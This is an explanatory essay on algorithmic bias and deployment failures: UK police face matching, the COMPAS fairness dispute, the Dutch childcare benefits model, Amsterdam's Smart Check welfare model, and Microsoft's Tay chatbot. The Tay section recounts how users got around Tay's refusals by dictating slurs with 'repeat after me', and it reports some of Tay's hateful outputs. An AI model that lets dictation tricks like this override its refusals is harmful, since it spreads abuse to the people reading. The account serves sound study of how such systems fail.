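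The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The resulting report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), reused a 2022 Metropolitan Police dataset that was first used to test another company's algorithm. It contained pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and about 180,000 custody photographs balanced by race and sex. In 3,513 searches, the right person was in the database. In another 3,914, the right person was absent, so any result above the threshold was a false positive. The last six columns show how often these false positives occurred.

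| Threshold | Right person found | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

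At 0.80, the false positive rate for both sexes together was 5.5 per cent for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. The margin of error for the white figure is as large as the figure itself, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but chance cannot explain the gap. The strictest threshold, 0.90, removed false positives, but the algorithm found 97.9 per cent of the Asian people who were in the database, 91.3 per cent of the white people and 86.9 per cent of the Black people.

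A false positive is mainly a risk to someone in the database, who may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the searched picture, so it also matters whose pictures the police search. The laboratory calculated which groups would come up first in false results at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched pictures of each group in proportion to its arrests, and concluded that the mix of searched pictures can matter more than the algorithm's bias. The algorithm still had a large effect in this calculation, as Asian men accounted for about 7 per cent of the arrests but 27 per cent of the false top candidates, while white men accounted for 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the candidates.

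The Home Office had draft findings in March 2024, and its ministers learned of the bias that October, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reconstructs what the police did from internal documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council heard the results in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

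Some of the matches lost in the fall from 56 to 14 per cent would have been wrong, so the fall does not show how many good leads the police lost. In the laboratory, even the strictest setting in the table found 92 per cent of the people who were in the database. But those photographs were mostly clear, and blurred pictures from real cases probably score lower, so the police may well have lost more good leads than the test suggests. To find out, they would need to record how many matches at each threshold were correct.

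The Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to disclose the current threshold. The Home Office's summary says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances", but it also says that at the setting police use, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate, and the gaps between groups were large at those thresholds.

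The government's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match, and that police treat a match as a lead, not as evidence. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. American cases give some reason to doubt that human checks are enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. It describes how people use the systems as a key part of the problem.

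The Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, in an inspection due to start by the end of March 2026. In March, the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on every force to test routinely for bias, including bias caused by who is put on a watchlist. By September the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, and the forces had accepted all of them at least in part, according to Winson in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.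 Essex Police paused its live cameras, which scan passers-by, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to Biometric Update's *National Physical Laboratory* topic page.

The government has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia, which it expected to bring into operation in 2026. The Home Office reports that this algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between groups. That improves on the old algorithm, but the police still have to use those settings. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found that the old algorithm's gap in false positives was already not statistically significant, and the algorithm still found 97 per cent of the people it should have. The Home Office plans to monitor the new service but lets the police change its settings nationally, so forces that want more leads could press for a lower threshold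 again.

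## Choosing a definition of fairness before launch

A developer who measures errors for each group still has to decide which error rates should be equal across groups. Different measures can favour different groups, and the developer cannot settle which one to use by collecting more data. In 2016 this problem led to a public dispute about COMPAS, the score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

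### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe, now called equivant, made COMPAS. The software's scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Its recidivism score runs from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Northpointe told ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, that the factors included education and employment, but it kept the calculations secret.

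ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they kept only the pretrial scores, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. They looked up each person's later court and jail records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies were more interested in these scores than in low ones.

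| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk people who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk label. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

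equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected this conclusion. The company said the reporters had chosen statistics that took no account of the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. Its defence rests on the last row of the table, where a higher-risk label means roughly the same thing for both groups. Statisticians call this predictive parity.

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the score on similar grounds, though they said they were not advocating for COMPAS. They tested the score for calibration, which here means that defendants with the same score are equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

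Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS label reoffended at similar rates. Among those labelled low risk, 29 per cent of white defendants and 35 per cent of Black defendants reoffended. The figures were 53 and 56 per cent for medium risk, and 73 and 75 per cent for high risk. The remaining differences, if anything, favoured Black defendants, who reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same label. ProPublica accepted that about 60 per cent of people with higher-risk labels reoffended in both groups, but its complaint was about the 40 per cent who did not.

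Two criticisms of ProPublica's analysis are weaker than others. Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism score for people on probation or parole, but Broward County used it on people awaiting trial, so its errors there mattered. They also objected to combining medium and high scores. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the racial gap grew, and Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to have a high score.

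Other criticisms are sounder. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important mistake in the two-year data. Among people followed for less than two years, ProPublica kept those who reoffended but removed those who did not. This inflates both groups' reoffending rates and the share of higher-risk labels that proved right. It should hardly change the false positive and false negative rates, because each covers only people with the same outcome. ProPublica also told Northpointe that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, although its own table shows the reverse.

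A third criticism concerns ProPublica's claim that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, past crimes and later reoffending. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* reconstructed parts of the formula from public data and disputed some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contained. Such an adjustment can attribute part of the effect of age to race, for example if it uses only broad age bands when risk scores fall steeply among young adults and slowly afterwards.

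Northpointe's defence has gaps too. A score can be equally accurate across groups without being very accurate. Given two defendants, COMPAS ranked their risk correctly about 64 per cent of the time in ProPublica's data, and 68 per cent in Northpointe's own study. *The Age of Secrecy* also suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed, and defendants can hardly check them because the formula is secret. Finally, new arrests are a proxy for new crimes and depend on policing as well as behaviour, so a score can be calibrated for arrests but not for crimes.

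### Why both sides could be right

The two sides' main figures can both be correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that if a flag is equally reliable in two groups with different reoffending rates, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

The proof uses only counting. In a group of N people, let p be the share who reoffend, FNR (false negative rate) the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend.

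1. The group has pN reoffenders, and the score flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. For each flagged reoffender, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged people who do not reoffend. The number of false positives is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate, FPR, is this number divided by everyone who does not reoffend, which is (1 − p)N.

N cancels out, leaving

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

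Suppose a score works equally well by Northpointe's standard in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60 per cent of flagged people reoffend and the score misses 40 per cent of reoffenders. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

| | Group A (p = 50%) | Group B (p = 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged reoffenders | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 100 |
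| All who do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13% |

People in group A who will not reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The developer can remove this gap only by giving up something else. If it raises group B's false positive rate to match group A's 40 per cent, while still missing 40 per cent of reoffenders, only a third of the flags in group B will be right. If it instead lowers group A's rate to group B's 13 per cent and keeps the flags equally reliable, the score will miss 80 per cent of group A's reoffenders.

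ProPublica's figures fit the same equation. About 51 per cent of the Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of the white defendants:

Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448

White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The equation also shows that the base rates account for roughly three-quarters of the gap ProPublica found. If both groups had the PPV and FNR that COMPAS had for all defendants together, their false positive rates would still be about 42 and 26 per cent. Northpointe therefore could not have removed the gap just by making a label equally reliable for both groups. The gap can still be harmful, and the base rates may partly reflect unequal policing.

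*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related theorem about scores themselves rather than flags above a threshold. The theorem concerns three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score among people who do not reoffend is the same in both groups, and so is the average score among people who do. All three can hold together only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Meeting them even approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any method of assigning risk, including a judge's own estimates.

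### What has to be settled in advance

People can use data to estimate the harm each definition would cause, but they still have to decide which harm to accept. Each side has a good argument for its choice. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score is not calibrated within groups, a judge has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. But a defendant who would not have reoffended gains little from knowing that the high-risk label is reliable on average. That person cares about the chance of being wrongly given the label, which in Broward County depended heavily on race.

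The choice also depends on what happens to people who are flagged, so a developer cannot defend one definition for every use of a score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged people a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between the groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a higher-risk label in Broward County had meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have spent an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who did not reoffend. If the label had brought only voluntary help with housing or addiction, false positives would have done less harm. The score's failure to flag almost half of the white reoffenders might then have been the more serious unfairness.

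The argument over COMPAS took place after the county had scored thousands of people. By then, Northpointe was defending a product and ProPublica a published finding, and each relied on the measure that supported its conclusion. Before launch, the developer and the deployer can decide what a flag will lead to, which measure should be equal across groups, how large a gap they will tolerate and what they will do if the live system exceeds it. Setting these terms early gives affected people a chance to object and makes it harder to switch to a more convenient measure later, although the terms may still be wrong.

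### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities skipped this step when they introduced a risk model for childcare benefits in 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they did not assess the model's effects on human rights before using it. The model scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. It used citizenship as an input and gave higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. The model also adjusted itself as it processed cases, and the civil servants who used it could not see why an applicant had received a high score.

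When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. The authorities could accuse parents of fraud over a missing signature or a late payment and demand that they repay large sums at once. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent.

The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

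Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of a scandal that also involved harsh repayment rules and officials who ignored warnings. The authorities had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, so they had an incentive to seize funds whether or not an accusation was correct. A test of error rates could have shown that the model was sending the wrong people to investigators, though it would not have softened the rules.

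### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019 and wanted to avoid another scandal. Caseworkers already screened every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find a higher proportion of applications with real errors. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

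The city adopted an unusual number of safeguards. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual inputs. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and obvious proxies such as postcodes. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights. It also describes three layers of human review, in which one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

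Amsterdam also gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them on applicants' data, which privacy law prevented it from handing over. Rotterdam, by contrast, had told the same journalists that it never ran tests for whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* used the results to compare four definitions of fairness. These are its figures for the first model:

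| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but on the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants are worse off. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict. The third row uses ProPublica's measure, and the fourth uses Northpointe's, inverted to count mistakes instead of correct predictions.

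Amsterdam chose to make the measure in the second row equal across groups. It reasoned that needless investigations hurt people, so no group should bear more of them than another. It rejected the measure in the fourth row because it thought that measure focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions. Nobody had openly made this kind of choice for COMPAS, and Amsterdam made it before any applicant faced consequences.

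The second row can still hide a difference between the groups, because it divides by everyone in each group, including people whose applications did need investigating. In the figures above, about 47 per cent of Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 14 per cent of each group, it would have flagged 26 per cent of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 35 per cent of the non-Dutch ones. The two measures would be much closer among ordinary applicants, who rarely need investigating.

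### Correcting the model

The city had trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, so caseworkers' prejudices could have affected the labels. It tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

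The team also tested the caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data so that some examples counted for more than others. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. Among applicants whose cases had not deserved investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a suspicious application, including the part of that link the model could pick up through other inputs.

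On the earlier applications, reweighting almost eliminated the nationality gap in the city's chosen measure, and the model appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as expected mathematically. The disparity also grew for full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city did not notice this because it had not tested for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

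### The live pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model over a few months. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

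The model may have flagged too many people because its threshold was chosen on the training data, where more than half of the cases had deserved investigation. Caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients, so such a threshold would be too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones.

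Chance may also explain some of the gap. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 12 per cent of 800 men and 14.6 per cent of 800 women, a relative difference of 22 per cent. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight even if the model treated men and women alike. So the pilot gave the city good reason not to trust the earlier correction, but 1,600 applications were too few to measure the new bias precisely.

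However, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the pilot produced positive results on the chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. Lighthouse Reports' account is better supported because it is based on counts of correct and incorrect flags that the city supplied. Those counts still have weaknesses, because the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results and the journalists could not check the individual records.

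### Objections from welfare recipients

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. In response to its comments, the team removed variables, including some that could cause bias, such as age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that Smart Check affected citizens' fundamental rights and that screening everyone this way was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

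None of the four measures could have answered this objection, because they compare how a model treats different groups, and the Participation Council thought the city should not score applicants at all. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on benefit recipients' views of AI and uses Smart Check as an example. It suggests that such distrust is hard to remove, since even a hypothetical right of appeal increased recipients' trust only slightly.

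The city went ahead with the pilot anyway. Amsterdam's elected councillors learned of it only in the month it was due to begin, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the city was informing them rather than asking for a vote. So mostly officials and experts chose the fairness measure, although the choice was about which residents would bear the system's mistakes.

### Stopping Smart Check

Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model but could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. Groot Wassink later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

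One reading is that the safeguards failed. Before the pilot, the city stated in its Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did. Years of testing and expert approval had made the city confident in a model that did not work as promised on new applicants. The people it affected had asked the city to stop more than a year before the pilot. In de Zwart's view, the city had used every recommended responsible AI tool on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea".

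The other reading is that the safeguards worked, since they led the city to stop. It tested for bias, found some, tried to correct it, and ran a limited trial to check the correction. The correction did not hold, and the city ended the project within months. The national tax authorities, who had no comparable test for their model, had taken years to acknowledge the harm it caused.

The first reading is more convincing for the tests before the pilot, and the second for the pilot itself. In tests on old applications, the team found a real fault but was wrongly reassured that the repair had worked. The pilot then exposed the problem while the number of applicants was still small, though some of them may have been investigated needlessly in the process.

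When Amsterdam stopped using the model, it went back to caseworkers whose screening, by its own analysis, was biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, described this as choosing to return to a process with its own biases. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. It had decided beforehand how to judge the model, but it does not seem to have set a standard for the caseworkers to meet if the model failed.

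### Dutch policy since the pilot

The Dutch still disagree about whether better tests are enough. In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government set up after the childcare scandal, urged the government to stop data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). A member of the commission called the government's pragmatic approach "untenable" in an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026). Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls on all states to prohibit risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. It describes fairness measures as a limited tool because discrimination by these systems is not only a technical problem.

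The government has so far preferred voluntary testing. Later in May, the home affairs minister refused to make the commission's discrimination test compulsory, even though parliament had passed a motion in favour, according to DutchNews.nl's *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026). The test is a self-assessment for public bodies. By early July the Dutch standards institute had published NTA 8047, which sets out methods for testing profiling algorithms for discrimination, according to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026). In *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), the research organisation TNO, which helped write the agreement, describes it as a practical guideline for public bodies that need to know whether an algorithm is fair.

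## Letting a chatbot learn from the public

Before Smart Check launched, Amsterdam's officials chose the past investigations it would learn from. A chatbot that learns from its users, however, keeps collecting training data after launch from anyone who talks to it. Users may therefore turn it into a different system from the one the developer tested. Microsoft's Tay, which posted racist messages on Twitter in March 2016, became the standard example of this danger, although many of its worst messages had a simpler cause.

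### XiaoIce and the plan for Tay

When Microsoft built Tay, about 40 million people in China were already using its chatbot XiaoIce, according to Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president. People turned to XiaoIce after losing a job or having their heart broken, and often told it that they loved it, according to a Santa Clara University article comparing it with Tay. Microsoft had also released a similar chatbot in Japan. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* pointed out that neither had caused anything like the trouble that followed Tay's release in the United States.

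Commentators soon attributed the difference to China's tighter restrictions on speech, which New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) notes. Under this explanation, XiaoIce met less hostile material and fewer people who wanted to publish it. Nobody tested the explanation, but it fits a later episode. In August 2017, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese company Tencent had taken XiaoIce off its messaging app QQ after the chatbot told users that its Chinese dream was to go to America. Evidently, XiaoIce could also embarrass the companies that hosted it. Its success showed that millions of people enjoyed talking to it, but gave Microsoft little evidence of how Americans on Twitter would treat a similar product.

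Tay had the persona of a 19-year-old American woman. Microsoft built it from anonymised public data and from material by comedians, and said it wanted to learn how people talk to each other online. Before launch, Microsoft researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it.

Microsoft did plan for some abuse. Tay had prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold. Sources at the company told BuzzFeed News that Tay also had filters for vulgar language. Lee later wrote that his colleagues had done "a lot of filtering", studied how diverse groups of users got on with Tay, and stress-tested it under various conditions. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) quotes Lee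 as saying that the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience". That goal suggests the testers mostly checked whether well-meaning people would like the chatbot, rather than whether hostile users could make it say something vile.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay went live on 23 March 2016. It gained more than 50,000 followers within a day and posted over 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, or roughly 100 a minute.

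Users soon found that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after the words "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News reproduced an exchange in which a user tried to provoke an antisemitic remark. Tay declined to comment, so the user started the repeating game and dictated the remark. The refusal shows that Tay had some protection against questions on sensitive subjects, but the repeat function bypassed it because Tay only had to copy the user's words.

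A second function had the same weakness. Tay could circle a face in a photograph and post a caption over it, and somebody exploited this by sending it a picture of Hitler. Neither trick required technical skill. Word of them spread on 4chan and 8chan, two message boards where many users enjoyed this kind of sabotage, and others joined in after seeing the results on Twitter.

Microsoft's staff removed some of the worst tweets while Tay was still running. Some users demanded that the company stop editing the chatbot, using the hashtag #JusticeForTay. Microsoft took Tay offline less than a day after the launch.

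On 30 March, according to Rivas and colleagues, Microsoft's developers accidentally put Tay back online while testing repairs. It posted the same message over and over, telling users that they were too fast and should rest. The posts appeared in more than 200,000 people's feeds, and Microsoft made the account private. Microsoft was apparently testing a faulty chatbot while it could still post to the public account. Hostile users played no part in this second failure.

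### How much Tay learned

Microsoft's explanation changed within two days. In its first emailed statement, which Snopes (2016) reproduced, the company called Tay a machine learning project and said some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". In a blog post on 25 March, Lee instead blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but, as Fortune (2016) noted, did not say what the oversight was.

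In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer argued that users had dictated to Tay and taught it nothing. He wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause of the objectionable ones was "almost always dictation". The Verge also searched Tay's tweets, but concluded more cautiously that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written. Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample, so others cannot check his stronger claim.

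Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, looked for the technical cause on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), and blamed poor quality control for leaving a hidden "repeat after me" feature in the released product. He inferred that part of Tay ran on ALICE, an old open-source collection of handwritten chatbot rules, or something like it, and that Microsoft had added rules against trolls without removing the "repeat after me" rule. Thomas worked from Tay's public behaviour rather than its code, so the ALICE connection remains a plausible guess.

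Tay also made offensive statements that users had not dictated. During an ordinary conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, whom it called the inventor of atheism. Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Tay may not have learned such remarks from users, because its developers had trained it on public data before launch, and those data could have contained the same associations.

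| Possible cause | Evidence that would reveal it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Tay copied a user's words | An instruction to repeat appears just above the offensive tweet | Documented in many conversations |
| Tay had picked up the association before launch | Tay gives the same answer when nobody has yet abused it | Possible for the Gervais and Holocaust replies, but untested |
| Tay learned from abusive users after launch | One user's words turn up unprompted in replies to other people | Widely reported, but no published record establishes it |

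Rivas and colleagues support the third explanation. Relying on earlier accounts, they write that Microsoft added every new conversation to a database on which the model retrained itself, and that Tay absorbed the phrases it repeated. They also say that Tay went from praising humans to hating everybody "in minutes", but the times they print for those two tweets are more than 12 hours apart, and the tweets were replies to different people. The deterioration over those hours is equally consistent with learning and with more users discovering the repeat function.

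To find out whether abusive conversations had changed Tay's model or users had only exploited its repeat function, Microsoft could have asked the same innocent questions of a copy from before the launch and a copy from the last hour, then compared the answers. It has never published such a test. The cause matters because a developer can delete a repeat function in an afternoon, but if abusive conversations have changed the model, the developer has to restore an earlier version and then find a way to stop the next group of users from changing it again.

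### The case for a special duty of care

Lee apologised and wrote that Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". In the company's defence, he argued that researchers cannot improve such systems without putting them in front of many people, often in public. By his account, Microsoft had prepared in good faith but missed one weakness, which a group of hostile people then found.

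Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that the weakness was not a one-off. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. The code of ordinary software is fixed at release, and when users report an error, someone who understands the code can usually trace the cause and write a patch. Learning software keeps changing, so users may soon turn it into a different program from the one tested before launch. Its developers also struggle to trace a bad answer to a specific part of the model, which makes errors hard to correct.

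They conclude from this that developers of learning software should expect behaviour that nobody planned. Microsoft might not have been able to predict the repeat-after-me attack, but it should have expected something unforeseen to happen. Not knowing what a program will do therefore does not excuse the developer for what it does. The same researchers had made this argument about artificial agents in 2008, eight years before Tay.

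They set out four obligations for developers whose software learns directly from the public. The first is to control the environment where it starts learning, for instance by using volunteers and regulating what they can feed into it. The second is to accept outside review, similar to the ethics boards that approve university experiments on people, backed by better law. The third is to be open about what is unknown about the system. The fourth is to do more testing and filtering than ordinary software needs, and to wait longer before the software affects anyone outside the team.

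If Ottenheimer and Thomas are right, the paper's argument has a gap. A rule that copies the user's words is ordinary software, and a developer can find it by reading the list of rules, so Tay would be a poor example of the special dangers of learning. But a fault that a routine inspection could have caught is harder to excuse than one that arose unpredictably from thousands of conversations, so their account does little to excuse Microsoft.

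Wolf and colleagues' proposal for monitoring is sound whichever explanation is correct. They call human monitoring in the first 24 hours the minimum of professional conduct, and argue that it would have kept all of the offensive tweets from the public. This would work only if people approved each tweet before it appeared, since deleting tweets afterwards leaves time for screenshots. At Tay's average of 100 tweets a minute, nine reviewers working at once could have kept up if each tweet took five seconds to check. Such a system could not have served XiaoIce's 40 million users, but Tay was an experiment, and Microsoft could have limited how fast it posted. Attackers who never saw their words appear would also have had less reason to continue.

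The proposal to start with volunteers is less convincing by itself. Microsoft had already studied Tay with groups of users, and people who volunteer to help a company tend to behave well. A controlled trial would have needed some volunteers assigned to misbehave.

### Blaming the users

Much of the first commentary was about the people who had abused Tay. Wired told readers in a headline that it was their fault the chatbot had become "such a jerk", and others called Tay a mirror of society. The AI developer Alex Champandard objected to blaming bot developers at all. "You don't blame Photoshop for what users make!" he wrote. He feared that blaming developers would halt progress in creative AI.

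The computer scientist Joanna Bryson answered him in *Bot authoring is not tool building*. People use Photoshop to make their own pictures, she argued, whereas Tay was a single finished product that Microsoft had made and invited people to talk to. If Microsoft had sold a kit for building chatbots and 4 per cent of customers had built abusive ones, she would have condemned those customers, though she would still have discussed regulating the kit. Because Microsoft made Tay, she held the company responsible for what Tay posted. She praised Microsoft for accepting this responsibility, and argued that existing techniques could already keep chatbots under control on Twitter.

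Other critics focused on Tay's design. Caroline Sinders said a bot has a design flaw if people can teach it to be racist. The game developer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had harassed, said designers in 2016 had failed if they were not asking "how could this be used to hurt someone". Madhumita Murgia of the Telegraph, quoted in Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, suspected Microsoft would present the affair as a well-meant experiment and start a debate about hateful Twitter users.

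The users who dictated slurs were to blame for doing so, but that does not excuse Microsoft, because their conduct was easy to foresee. Twitter's chief executive had admitted in 2015 that the company was bad at dealing with abuse and trolls. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Tay might have done better on a more closely moderated site, such as the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The developer chooses the site, the functions and the speed of the launch, but cannot control who turns up. The developer's mistakes are therefore the useful ones to study for anyone preparing another release.

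### What Microsoft changed

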